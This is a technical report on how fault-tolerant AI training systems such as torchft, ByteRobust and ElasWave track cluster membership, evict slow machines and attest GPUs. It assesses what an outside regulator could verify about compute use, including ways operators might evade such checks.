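Each replica makes the check in item 2 above on its own, and the results can differ. In an example from Salpekar and colleagues, a GPU in replica 0 finishes exchanging gradients with its partner in replica 1 but fails before it finishes with those in replicas 2 and 3. Replica 1 goes on to step 100 while replicas 2 and 3 are set to repeat step 99, so the replicas briefly differ on whether the run has completed step 99.

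At the next report to the consensus service, FT-HSDP treats the replicas with the highest step number as healthy. The others copy the model from them and send zeros, as a repaired replica does. So replicas 2 and 3 can spend a step without contributing even if their hardware is working.

If each replica signed a log entry at the end of step 99, honest machines would sign contradictory entries, which an outsider might mistake for evidence of a fork. The obvious remedy is for replicas to wait for the next agreement before signing, and to record the first step of the new epoch rather than the moment of the failure. A verifier could then treat conflicting logs from before that agreement as normal, but would have good reason to investigate two conflicting records of the agreement itself.

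### How quickly the replicas agree

The replicas consult the consensus service at the start of every step, even if nothing has failed. In an early version, this took 9 seconds at 100,000 GPUs, almost half of a 20-second step. Salpekar and colleagues reduced it to 700 milliseconds, or 3.5% of a step.

These figures limit how closely an outsider could be involved. If a regulator had to approve every step and took five seconds each time, training would slow by a fifth. Approving only changes of membership would require about 160 approvals a day, one when a replica leaves and one when it returns. At five seconds each, they would take about 13 minutes a day, or less than 1% of the time. Failures already stall the run for minutes, so a few more seconds would hardly be noticeable. Sending signed records to the regulator afterward would delay training even less, but the regulator could then only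 detect an improper change, not prevent it.

The figure of 160 approvals applies if the regulator only needs to track replicas. If it also wanted to know which of the 8,192 GPUs in a returning replica were new, the replica could collect the GPUs' statements during its ten-minute repair. The training loop would not have to wait, but the replica's lead would need to have the statements ready by the time it asks to rejoin.

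### The quorum record in torchft

Salpekar and colleagues do not specify the format of the list that their consensus service produces, but a similar list is public in torchft, a library for PyTorch, the open-source software that many companies use to train AI models. PyPI's *torchft*, the project's page on a public index of Python software, includes FT-HSDP's general method among those the library offers and lists a build from May 2026. The library lets membership change between training steps. The PyTorch project has also combined it with Monarch, a tool for starting and managing a cluster's processes.

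One server, the lighthouse, coordinates the whole run. Each replica has a manager, which by default contacts the lighthouse every tenth of a second to show that the replica is alive. Before a step, the managers ask for a quorum, meaning the set of replicas that will take part together. The lighthouse waits for replicas to check in and then returns a Quorum object, which contains one QuorumMember object for each replica. PyTorch's *Coordination (Low Level API)* lists the following fields, with a warning that they may change while the library is in development:

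| Object | Field | Content | Possible use to an outside verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum | quorum_id | Number of the current quorum | Putting epochs in order |
| Quorum | participants | List of all members | Membership view, by replica |
| Quorum | created | Time when the server created the quorum | Start of the epoch, by the operator's clock |
| QuorumMember | replica_id | Text name of the replica | Following a replica between epochs |
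| QuorumMember | address | Network address of the replica | Locating it in the cluster |
| QuorumMember | store_address | Address of its store, a server its processes share | Little |
| QuorumMember | step | Training step of the replica | Showing which replicas were behind |
| QuorumMember | world_size | Number of processes in the replica | Rough count of its GPUs |
| QuorumMember | shrink_only | Whether the quorum may only lose members | Showing whether new replicas could join |
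| QuorumMember | timeout | Time limit for the request | Little |
| QuorumMember | data | Optional extra data | Carrying other evidence |

This has most of what an epoch record needs, including a number, a start time and a list of members. The step field shows which members were behind when the epoch began.

PyTorch's documentation describes quorum_id only as the number of the current quorum, without saying when it changes. *Resilient Large-Scale Training* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a log from AMD of a torchft run on AMD GPUs with two groups, each of which held a complete model. When one group failed at step 247, the other reconfigured itself for quorum number 5 and continued alone, completing steps 248 and 249 without reconfiguring again. The number evidently changes only when the membership changes, so it counts membership epochs. However, the log shows only one failure,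 and other events might also raise the number.

The list of participants has the same ambiguity as Meta's. According to PyTorch's *Manager*, a replica can belong to a quorum without participating in the current step, and replicas may reach different decisions about whether to commit a step. In one of the library's two modes, a fixed number of replicas train while the others are spares that send zero gradients, so a replica might be a member for weeks without training. The manager keeps a running total of the batches committed across all replicas, so five replicas in two steps add ten, but it does not record in that total which replicas processed them.

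### Why the old and new groups must overlap

PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* states that the lighthouse can change the membership safely only if at least one replica belongs to both the old group and the new one. Suppose that replicas A, B and C have reached step 500. If the next quorum consists of C and D, then D copies the current model from C and the run continues. If it consists of D and E, which have just come back with a checkpoint from step 400, they would train the last 100 steps again and produce a second version of the run's history, while A, B and C might still hold the first.

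Torchft does not guarantee the overlap, but the operator can set how long the lighthouse waits for replicas to join, and a longer wait makes it more likely that some members of the previous quorum will be among them. When Meta loses one replica of 12, the other 11 carry over and the condition holds easily. It fails if the whole cluster loses power and restarts from storage, because no replica stays active throughout. In that case, only the checkpoint connects the old epoch to the new one.

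Overlap could also help with attestation, because a replica that belongs to both groups has both lists and could sign a statement that one followed the other. The statement would be harder to forge if all 11 surviving replicas signed it with keys held in their chips, although the operator controls all 11.

The other danger PyTorch describes is two lighthouses running at once. If some replicas connect to one and some to the other, each lighthouse can form its own quorum and the run splits into two, which engineers call a split brain. An operator can prevent this by requiring a majority of replicas for every quorum. With 12 replicas, each quorum would need at least seven, so two simultaneous quorums would need 14. PyTorch adds that a majority of the previous members must also be able to reach the same lighthouse as the current ones.

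Operators have reasons to set the minimum lower. Hou and colleagues set it to one, so their surviving group could continue on its own. With that setting, only having a single lighthouse prevents a split. The researchers suggest running several copies of the lighthouse for reliability, but according to PyTorch, that would be dangerous unless the copies acted as a single lighthouse.

All these precautions protect against accidents, but an operator could still fork the training history deliberately by starting a second lighthouse, pointing half of the replicas to it and letting both halves continue from the same checkpoint. The two lighthouses could then issue quorums with the same quorum number but different members.

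### What an outsider could not check

The quorum record does not identify individual devices. A replica's name is text that the operator chooses; in the AMD setup, it comes from a setting when the job starts. A Quorum object for Meta's test would have 12 entries for about 98,000 GPUs. If the operator replaced a server inside replica 0, the record might show that the replica left and returned, but not which chips changed.

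None of the documented fields contains a signature, so a copy of the record is no evidence of who produced it. The record also lacks a hash of the previous one, so the operator could later rewrite quorum 4 without leaving a sign in quorum 5. The earlier record may not survive, since Hou and colleagues describe the lighthouse as keeping little more than the current quorum and step numbers. An operator who wanted a history would have to save each record separately.

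Meta's testing shows how little such a list proves without signatures from the chips. Running frequent tests on 100,000 GPUs was impractical, so the engineers built a tool that imitates a training run on ordinary processors. It replaces the parts of the software that use GPUs with stand-ins, many of which skip the calculations. The tool revealed the 9-second delay in agreeing on a quorum, and the improved version took 700 milliseconds both in the imitation and on the real GPUs when they arrived. The imitation was good enough to debug the membership software, so that software can produce a plausible list for a cluster that does not exist.

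The library might not need much change to carry the missing information. Its optional data field could hold the root of a Merkle tree of all the chips in a replica, a signature from the replica's lead, and the hash of the previous quorum. As documented, the field only passes data along with the quorum request, so someone would still have to check the signatures, and the lighthouse would have to refuse replicas whose evidence failed.

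## Evicting slow machines and moving work: ByteRobust and ElasWave

Machines in Meta's runs usually left because something broke, but operators also remove machines that still work but are slow. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes servers in Amazon's clusters that pass the standard health checks and then lag in real training. Heat is a common cause. The paper lists one GPU running at 1.93 GHz at 50°C and another at 1.38 GHz at 77°C. Because the other machines wait for the slowest one, a few stragglers can hold up thousands of GPUs. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs whose step time rose from 4 seconds to more than 200. Tracing pointed to slow computation in two replicas.

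A machine can be slow without being faulty. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, found stragglers in 42.5% of the production jobs they studied. According to a summary in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the main causes were unevenly divided work and software pauses. Zhang and Shen (2025), in *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs*, ran 350 small jobs on identical GPUs and traced the stragglers to competition for processor time and network bandwidth, never to the GPUs' own calculations. The slowdowns lasted between a tenth of a second and seven minutes.

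### How ByteRobust finds a suspect

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe ByteRobust, which manages the company's training jobs. It checks for operating-system faults every 2 seconds, GPU faults every 10 and network faults every 30. If a check clearly points to one machine, for instance because a GPU has disappeared, ByteRobust stops the job and evicts that machine. Otherwise it tries the following in order:

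1. It tests the GPUs and the connections within and between machines, and evicts any machine that fails.
2. If every machine passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job on the same machines.
3. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code.
4. If that doesn't help, it looks for a machine that silently computes wrong numbers, by replaying a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines.

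The replay needs only two rounds. With 24 machines numbered from 0, ByteRobust first forms six groups of four consecutive machines, and then six groups of machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six. If machine 13 is faulty, the replay fails in the group 12, 13, 14, 15 and then in the group 1, 7, 13, 19, and machine 13 is the only one in both.

Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, eviction after the quick checks resolved 32.5% of failures, and replay resolved 1.2%. A plain restart resolved another 22.7% without anyone finding a cause.

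### Why healthy machines leave too

Hangs and slowdowns often produce no error message. In these cases ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each training process, which lists the functions the process is running. Most healthy machines should have identical traces. ByteRobust treats machines with different traces as outliers, looks for a parallel group that they share, and evicts the whole group. In an example with 16 machines, machine 15 stalls and machines 12, 13 and 14 get stuck exchanging data along the same pipeline, so ByteRobust evicts all four. For a slowdown, ByteRobust repeats the comparison every ten seconds for five rounds and evicts the group it flagged most often.

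In one production case, a pipeline of six machines hung and ByteRobust evicted all six. Several days of stress testing then showed that two had defective GPU cores. Wan and colleagues say that in a job on 9,600 GPUs, a group may contain eight machines of which only one or two are faulty. They accept evicting six or seven healthy machines because a longer search would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

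### How standbys take over

ByteRobust fills the gaps with warm standbys. These machines install the training software, test themselves and go into a low-power sleep, checking periodically for a signal to start. When the signal comes, they continue past the point where their code was waiting and join the run. To decide how many to keep, ByteRobust estimates the chance $p$ that a machine fails in a day and treats the number of failures $X$ among $n$ machines as binomial. It then keeps the smallest number of standbys $s$ for which

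$$\Pr[X \le s] \ge 0.99, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p).$$

For a job on 1,024 machines, this gives four standbys. Evicting a group of eight would use all four, and the scheduler would have to find four more elsewhere. A registered pool listing only the active machines and standbys would therefore be too small.

Standby machines at other companies may be running other work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company gives each large job the 16 healthiest of the 18 servers in a rack and runs lower-priority work on the other two. Its main training run used 6,144 GPUs, which at 64 per rack would fill 96 racks and leave another 768 GPUs in them for other jobs. If those GPUs were recorded as "standby", an outsider might wrongly assume they were idle.

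Wan and colleagues report results from two production runs on 9,600 GPUs, one lasting three months and the other one month. Productive training took up to 97% of elapsed time, though the share fell later in both runs as new code caused failures and the hardware became less reliable. Of the 300 incidents that ByteRobust resolved, 199 ended with an eviction after automated checks, 24 with an eviction based on stack traces, and 77 with a code change on the same machines.

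### One failure in ElasWave

ByteRobust replaces machines so that the division of work can stay the same. Kang, Xiang and colleagues built ElasWave for Huawei's Ascend processors (*ELASWAVE*, 2025). It continues with fewer machines and divides the work again. This requires resharding, or redistributing parts of the model, optimizer state or data among machines, because the old division usually no longer fits when the number of GPUs changes (*LiveR*, 2026).

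As a simplified example, suppose a model has two pipeline stages of six layers each, with three data-parallel workers per stage. Each worker processes a micro-batch of two samples at a time. If a micro-batch takes one unit of time per layer, it takes six units per stage. Then a worker in stage 1 fails.

1. **Resize the micro-batches.** The two remaining workers in stage 1 take three samples each instead of two. The total is still six, so the size of the whole batch does not change. But each layer in stage 1 now takes 1.5 units, and the stage takes 9 while stage 2 still takes 6.
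2. **Move layers.** ElasWave moves one layer to stage 2. Stage 1 now takes 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 units and stage 2 takes 7. Moving a second layer would make the times 6 and 8, which is worse.
3. **Raise the frequency.** If speed rises in proportion to frequency, raising the stage 1 processors from 1,400 to 1,500 MHz cuts their time to 7.5 × 1,400 / 1,500 = 7 units. Both stages then finish together. The processors can go up to 1,650 MHz, but ElasWave looks for the smallest increase that works, because high frequencies may wear out the hardware.
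4. **Realign the random numbers.** Training uses random numbers, for example to switch off parts of the model temporarily. ElasWave transfers the state of the random-number generators along with the samples and layers, so that each sample meets the same random choices as before.
5. **Edit the communication groups.** During a short pause between steps, before making the other changes, ElasWave removes the failed worker from its groups and adds only the missing connections.

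The second step is an optimization problem. ElasWave chooses the number of layers $\ell_i$ in each stage $i$, given its micro-batch size $m_i$, to make the slowest stage as fast as possible without running out of memory:

$$\min_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_P}\; \max_i\; T_i(\ell_i, m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{memory}_i(\ell_i, m_i) \le \text{capacity}_i.$$

In the simplified case, a run with five of its six workers keeps 6/7 (86%) of its speed. Dropping the whole affected replica, as torchft does, would leave at most 67% of the speed.

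Kang, Xiang and colleagues tested ElasWave on 96 processors in 12 servers. Editing the communication groups took 0.15 to 0.37 seconds for groups of 8 to 64 processors, compared with 12 to 16 seconds for a full rebuild. NVIDIA writes in a blog post about its communication library that a group's members can't change once the group exists, so adding a machine means repeating much of the setup. After losing one server while training a 34-billion-parameter model, ElasWave had 1.60 times the throughput of torchft and 1.35 times that of ReCycle, which passes a failed machine's work to others in the same pipeline stage.

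When torchft drops one of the three replicas, 64 processors keep working, while ElasWave can use 88. That ratio of about 1.38 explains only part of ElasWave's advantage over torchft. The advantage over both systems disappears when the failed processors add up to whole replicas. Kang, Xiang and colleagues call the system preliminary, and groups of 64 are weak evidence about how quickly 100,000 processors could adjust.

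### What changes while the list stays the same

After the failure in the simplified case, a list of chips would have one fewer entry, but it would not record that two of the remaining workers now process 50% more samples in each micro-batch and run at a higher frequency, or that a layer has moved. To repeat a training step, a verifier would need the list, these details, and a record of which random numbers went with which samples. Even then the result might differ slightly, because the new arrangement can add numbers in a different order and computers round after each addition. In a small fine-tuning test that went from eight processors to seven, realigning the random numbers reduced the average difference in training loss from 0.2% to 0.045%.

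ElasWave can also move work without removing any chips from the run. Kang, Xiang and colleagues deliberately slowed one worker until throughput fell to 81% of normal. ElasWave then moved some of the slow worker's load to other workers, which brought throughput back to about 90%.

GPUs changed roles on a larger scale in Reflection AI's reinforcement learning run, which used about 10,500 of them. Some generated answers and others used those answers to update the model. The ratio of the first group to the second varied from 3.9:1 to 5.4:1. If the total stayed constant, the second group ranged from about 1,640 to 2,140 GPUs. A list of all the GPUs would then have stayed the same throughout, even though hundreds of them would have switched between generating answers and updating the model.

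Even a machine's number in the job can change. NVIDIA's *Usage Guide* for its restart software describes an optional rule that removes a whole group of eight processes if one of them is unhealthy and renumbers the rest to close the gap. In a job with 32 processes, if process 3 fails, processes 0 to 7 leave and process 8 becomes process 0. A record that identified members by these numbers would appear to show process 0 surviving the failure. Identifying members by keys held in the chips would avoid this confusion.

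### What an eviction proves

An eviction shows only that the operator, or its software, decided to remove a machine, and the software makes many mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested Amazon's detection system and found that it flagged 12.4% of healthy machines as slow and missed 7.8% of the slow ones. At those rates, in a cluster of 1,000 machines with 50 slow ones, the system would flag 46 slow machines and about 118 healthy ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged machines would be healthy.

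Amazon's operators therefore respond in stages. If a suspicious machine isn't affecting the run, they keep it in and watch it. If it slows the run by about 10%, they wait for the next checkpoint to replace it, and if it slows the run by 20% or more, they replace it immediately. A removed machine can return to service after passing tests that take one to two hours.

This weakens the case for asking to see the broken chips. If ByteRobust evicts eight machines and an inspector finds that six of them work perfectly, that result is ordinary for an honest operator, but a dishonest one could produce it too. Measuring power use might not reveal an undeclared run either, because stress tests also keep the machines busy.

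A regulator could instead limit the total time that evicted machines spend outside the run. ByteRobust resolved 143 incidents by eviction during its three-month run. Suppose the 15 evictions based on stack traces each removed 64 GPUs, the other 128 each removed eight, and every GPU stayed out for three days. The total would be about 143,000 GPU-hours, or 0.7% of the 20.7 million in the run. An operator would have to explain a total far above such a figure, and the regulator would not have to judge each eviction separately.

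### New epoch or annotation

Each change described here could either start a new epoch in the membership record or be added to the current epoch as a signed note. None of these systems produces signed records for outsiders, so the division below between the two options is a suggestion.

| Change | List of active chips | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A standby replaces an evicted machine | Changes | New epoch |
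| The operator resizes the run | Changes | New epoch |
| A machine resets and rejoins | Same before and after | New epoch |
| The operator updates the training code | Same | New epoch |
| Layers, samples or machine numbers move | Same | Annotation |
| A chip's frequency changes | Same | Summary for the epoch |
| The operator watches a suspicious machine | Same | Optional annotation |

The case for annotating a standby's entry is that the standby is already in a registered pool, so nobody has to decide again whether to trust it. But a standby receives part of the model when it enters the run, and it may have been working on another job a minute earlier. A new epoch would give a definite time at which it stopped being available for other work. Replacing a group of eight would need only one new epoch.

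Resets are less clear, because the same chip returns with the same key. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a precedent. Its system, tested on up to 512 GPUs, swaps in spare machines in about 40 seconds, and the paper calls each such repair a recovery epoch. If a machine needs only a reset, the system clears the machine's state and treats it as its own replacement. A new epoch would give an outsider reason to demand fresh evidence from the chip, since the chip's earlier statement describes a state that no longer exists.

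A code update doesn't change the list of members, so by a strict definition it shouldn't end a membership epoch. However, if the attestation covers the training software, an update makes every member's evidence outdated at once. Opening a new epoch for each update would add little overhead, because ByteRobust's three-month run had only 32 code changes, about one every three days. ByteRobust also delays less urgent updates for up to 24 hours so that it can install them after the next failure, when an eviction may require a new epoch anyway.

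The best argument for also giving each reassignment of work its own epoch is that a verifier could then look up exactly which machine did what. PHOENIX already has each machine publish a description of its role, including the parts of the model it holds. But stragglers can come and go within seconds, and a system that rebalanced work each time could produce many epochs with identical lists of chips, making the few real membership changes hard to find. An annotation could provide the same information by giving the training step when the new division of work began and a hash of the full description.

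A chip slows down as it warms up and speeds up as it cools. Its frequency changes so often that a signed note for every change would be impractical. The chip could instead report its average frequency, or the number of cycles it ran, when the epoch closes.

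## How GPU servers are attested and admitted to clusters today

Torchft's membership list contains no signed evidence from the chips. NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs can supply such evidence as part of confidential computing, a feature meant to keep the host of a rented machine from reading the customer's data. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's processor encrypts with keys the host never gets. The customer can attach GPUs to this virtual machine after checking that they are genuine.

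### What a GPU's report contains

NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture. The company has published few details of the attestation process that follows, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed it for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), partly by intercepting calls in the driver and attestation software. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses that key to sign attestation reports. Each report identifies the driver and firmware versions and contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

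A program in the virtual machine then checks the GPU:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the signing key, through the chip's identity, to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root in case the driver has supplied a false one.
2. It asks NVIDIA's online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the report and checks the signature.
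4. It downloads the hashes that NVIDIA expects for that driver and firmware, and compares the 64 records with them.

Programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025).

A report that passes is strong evidence that a particular chip exists and runs firmware NVIDIA recognizes. It does not cover the training program or show which cluster or run the chip belongs to. The check also depends on NVIDIA at every step, which might trouble a treaty partner that distrusts the company or its government.

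### Linking the GPU to a nonce and a virtual machine

Intel (2026) documents a service that checks a virtual machine and its GPUs together. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and a report from each GPU. Intel checks the processor evidence and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA. Intel then returns a signed token that gives an overall pass or fail for the GPUs and separate results for each GPU, including a device identifier and the nonce. An outsider could use the identifiers to count distinct chips. But if NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and if NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel can run the GPU check itself, but it still needs NVIDIA's expected hashes and certificate status.

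In Intel's sample token, two GPUs have the same nonce. This shows that both answered the same challenge, but not that they are in the same server. An operator might forward the challenge to a GPU in another building and return that GPU's genuine report.

An encrypted channel links the virtual machine and the GPU more closely. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret and derive keys from it to protect the traffic between them. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys for an H100. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU works for only one virtual machine at a time, and the keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The old session therefore can't continue if the operator moves the GPU elsewhere, although the signature on the old report remains valid. The general problem of binding separate components into one trusted system,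 so that nobody can relay or substitute evidence, is still open. Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA listed it among the remaining challenges in a conference talk in June.

This attestation process suits a cloud customer better than an outside verifier. The customer chooses the software in the virtual machine and distrusts only the host. The operator of a training cluster controls both the host and the virtual machine's software, and could run software that skips the GPU check or reports a false result. An outside verifier would therefore have to know exactly which software the virtual machine should contain and check that its measurement matches that software.

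### From eight GPUs to a rack

GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, through chips called NVSwitches. For its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA offers a mode that assigns eight GPUs and four switches to a single virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the checking software gathers evidence from every device in this small, fixed set, compares the results with a policy, and then checks that the devices are connected in the expected arrangement. A server with a dead GPU would presumably fail this check, since the mode supports only complete systems of eight, but operators usually replace the whole server anyway.

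Hopper GPUs in this mode do not encrypt what they send over NVLink. Newer Blackwell GPUs do, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. This encryption helps control membership as well as protect secrecy, because a chip without the keys cannot join the exchange. O'Gara and colleagues suggested applying the same principle to whole clusters. However, NVLink encryption on these machines only covers traffic within a server, and one of Meta's replicas contains 1,024 servers.

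The unit of attestation is now growing from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors with confidential computing across the whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported the start of production in June 2026. Nertney and Gilson call it a challenge to attest the dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in such a rack as one system. If NVIDIA succeeds, a verifier of a cluster the size of Meta's would have about 1,400 racks to check instead of 12,288 servers. But a single result for a rack could also hide a split like Reflection AI's, in which some of the rack's servers do other work.

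### What attestation costs

Published timings of these checks are scarce. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs but did not measure attestation or virtual machine startup. When a single server joins a run, the time probably doesn't matter much, because a replica in Meta's system already takes ten minutes to repair. After a power failure, it could matter a great deal. Intel accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so attesting Meta's whole cluster would take 12,288 requests, or about 20 minutes at ten requests a second.

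The effect of confidential computing on speed is better known. Asad and Grunseid compared the same server with it on and off. With well-chosen settings, inference lost about 1–3% of its speed. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. If that figure held for a whole cluster, encryption would slow training more than permanently losing one of Meta's 12 replicas, which is 8.3% of the GPUs. The figure may not hold, since the test did not include traffic between servers.

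An outsider who only wants to identify chips may not need encrypted memory. Nertney and Gilson say that NVIDIA is extending attestation to other modes, including "out-of-band" attestation, which generally means collecting evidence through a separate management channel. Out-of-band attestation might avoid most of the overhead.

Another possibility is to recognize a GPU by its memory timing. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern stayed stable over six hours of heavy use, and they could use it to tell two GPUs apart, although the two were different products. A scan of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds. The method is meant for people who rent GPUs and run the test themselves. An operator running it for an outsider could submit made-up timings.

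### How a machine joins a C8s cluster

After a chip passes attestation, it still has to join a cluster. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes one way to connect the two steps. C8s is a confidential version of Kubernetes, widely used software that assigns programs to machines, called nodes. Programs that run together on a node form a pod. By default, C8s gives each pod its own confidential virtual machine, but an operator can instead run a whole node as a single confidential virtual machine. The second option suits training by a single company because the pods can share GPUs.

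A component called the Certificate Distribution Service decides who gets in. In the terms of RFC 9334, it is the verifier, and the machines that accept its certificates are relying parties. It runs in a confidential virtual machine too, and the operator checks its attestation by hand once, at setup. A new node then joins in five steps:

1. The node starts up, and its processor measures the firmware and the core of the operating system. If the node has GPUs, it adds their evidence.
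2. The service sends a nonce, and the node returns a signed report that incorporates it.
3. The service checks that the manufacturer's certificates lead to the signing key, that the signature and nonce are correct, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the measurement appears on an allow-list signed by the operator.
4. If everything passes, the node receives a credential. Each pod that starts on it generates its own key pair and gets a certificate for the public key. To get it, the pod presents evidence that covers the node's report, a hash of the pod's software and the new public key.
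5. The pod can now join an encrypted mesh, in which the two ends of every connection must show valid certificates.

Including the public key in the evidence prevents an attacker from copying a genuine report and using it with a different key. In C8s, software on each node also checks every program against a signed list and refuses to start any that isn't on it, even if Kubernetes's own scheduler tries to start it.

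### What happens when a node changes, fails or leaves

Updating a node's operating system changes its measurement, so the operator first signs a new allow-list that includes the new measurement. The node then restarts and goes through attestation again. Certificates last for hours, and every renewal requires fresh attestation. If the operator also removes the old measurement from the list, nodes that haven't updated can stay in the mesh until their certificates expire, and then the service refuses to renew them.

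C8s has no separate way to cancel a certificate, so when a node fails, nobody signs anything and its certificate stays valid until it expires. If certificates lasted six hours and a server failed permanently every 18 minutes, about 20 departed servers would have valid certificates at any time. A server that has lost power can't use its certificate, because its private key existed only in memory. But a server that the operator has falsely reported dead could stay in the mesh until its certificate expired. It could also leave and do other work, since C8s doesn't control what a machine does outside the mesh.

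The spare that replaces the dead node joins like any other new node. If it runs the same software, it has the same measurement. Asad and colleagues describe no statement linking its arrival to the dead node's departure, so an outsider would have to infer the replacement from the times of the two events.

If the service goes down, existing members can continue until their certificates expire, but no new members can join, including replacements. The operator runs two copies of the service to make an outage less likely. If both fail at once, the signing key is lost, and the operator has to set up the service again with a new key. Any history that relied on the old key's signatures would then need another link to later records.

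### Whether C8s keeps a history

Asad and colleagues do not describe a log of admissions. The service provides the current allow-list and the previous one, and they plan to add a complete history that nobody could rewrite. That history would record which software the operator had allowed, but not which machines had joined.

Anyone who connects to the service can still verify its attestation and then read the allow-list it is enforcing, without taking the operator's word for it. In their example of a client's request, Asad and colleagues also have the service sign a list of the pods' public keys and attestation references, which clients refresh as pods come and go. An outsider who saved every copy of this list would still miss any pod that joined and left between two copies, and any machine outside the mesh. C8s explicitly allows clusters that mix attested and unattested nodes.

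The operator could also start a second copy of the system and show it to a different verifier. The copy would have its own signing key, so the two verifiers would notice if they compared keys. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing hardware, so a valid signature is not conclusive proof.

### Members that check one another

C8s relies on one service to decide on admissions, whereas NVFlare, NVIDIA's open-source software for federated learning, spreads the job among the participants. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes how a new site sends the server a token containing its attestation evidence. The server checks the token and replies with its own, which the site also checks. After that, all sites periodically generate new tokens, exchange them and check everyone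 else's. If any token fails the check, the whole system shuts down.

With $n$ sites, each round takes $n(n-1)$ checks. Meta's 12 replicas would need 132 checks, which is easily manageable if one token can represent a whole replica. Treating each of the 12,288 servers as a site would require about 151 million. The shutdown rule would suit a small group of hospitals better than a large training cluster, where it would bring back the full stops that FT-HSDP was built to avoid.

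Mutual checks are most valuable when the participants have different interests. Two countries training a model together could each refuse to continue if the other's machines failed attestation, and each could keep the tokens as evidence. The checks are less valuable inside one company's cluster, where the same operator controls every participant. NVFlare skips sites that don't use confidential computing, so a successful round doesn't mean every participant has passed.

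### Identities that several machines share

Cloud services add and remove machines as demand changes, and their users don't want to check each new one. Jing, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures*, propose separating the check on the machine from the check on the service. Software called an infrastructure agent attests each machine and gives those that pass a secret key for the cluster. A second agent on the machine uses the key to decrypt the instructions for starting a program. It then hashes selected parts of them, such as configuration files, but not details like the amount of memory. The resulting hash identifies the service and is the same for every copy started with the same settings.

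One example is a medical program that sends scans to an image-recognition service running on GPUs. The program has the expected hash and compares it with the hash of whichever copy of the service it reaches. The service can grow from 100 machines to 200, or move to different hardware, without changing the program's check. The service may rely on other services, which it checks in the same way.

In a prototype on two servers without GPUs, these identities raised the median time to start a program from 17.7 to 18.0 milliseconds, and the time to connect to a service from 45–55 to 63–141 microseconds. These figures cover only identity handling, because Jing and colleagues had not yet finished the infrastructure agent that would attest the machines.

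All the machines present the same hash, which is convenient for users because they only need to know that the copy at the other end runs the right program on a sound machine. But a verifier of computing power needs to know whether there are 100 machines or 200, and whether any of them is also counted in another cluster, and can't learn either from a shared hash. The verifier could determine both from the device identifiers in the GPUs' reports, but an identity that depended on those identifiers would change with every repair.

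The design could serve both groups, although Jing and colleagues don't suggest this. The infrastructure agent must attest every machine before releasing the key, so it could record the device identifiers and give the verifier a signed list, while users continued to see only the shared identity. Departures would still be difficult because all the machines receive the same cluster key. A machine that left the service but stayed switched on could keep using the key until the operator replaced it on all the others.

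## Swarm attestation for networks whose devices come and go

The systems in the last section check machines one at a time. That can be too slow for thousands of small devices, such as sensors, factory controllers or drones, and a verifier may be within radio range of only a few of them. Researchers have therefore designed protocols for swarm attestation, or collective attestation, in which the devices check one another and pass on a combined result. Because the devices move and lose contact, these protocols have to handle absent members, as a record of a training cluster would also have to.

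### Counting along a tree

The first such protocol dates from 2015, when Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA*, arranged the devices in a tree. Before a device joins, the swarm's operator gives it a key pair, a certificate for the public key and a certificate for its software. The device and each of its neighbors then check each other's certificates and agree on a secret key. A round of attestation has five steps:

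1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, which creates an identifier for the round and sends it to its neighbors.
2. Each device treats the first neighbor that contacts it as its parent and passes the identifier on. The result is a spanning tree, a set of links that reaches every device without loops.
3. Each device sends its parent a proof of its current software, computed with their shared key, and two totals: how many devices below it passed and how many took part.
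4. The parent checks the proof against the software certificate it received when they became neighbors, and adds the child to its own totals.
5. The first device signs the final totals, the nonce and a hash of its own software, and sends them to the verifier.

The first device answers for itself separately, so in a swarm of $s$ devices the verifier accepts only if

$$\text{passed} = \text{took part} = s - 1.$$

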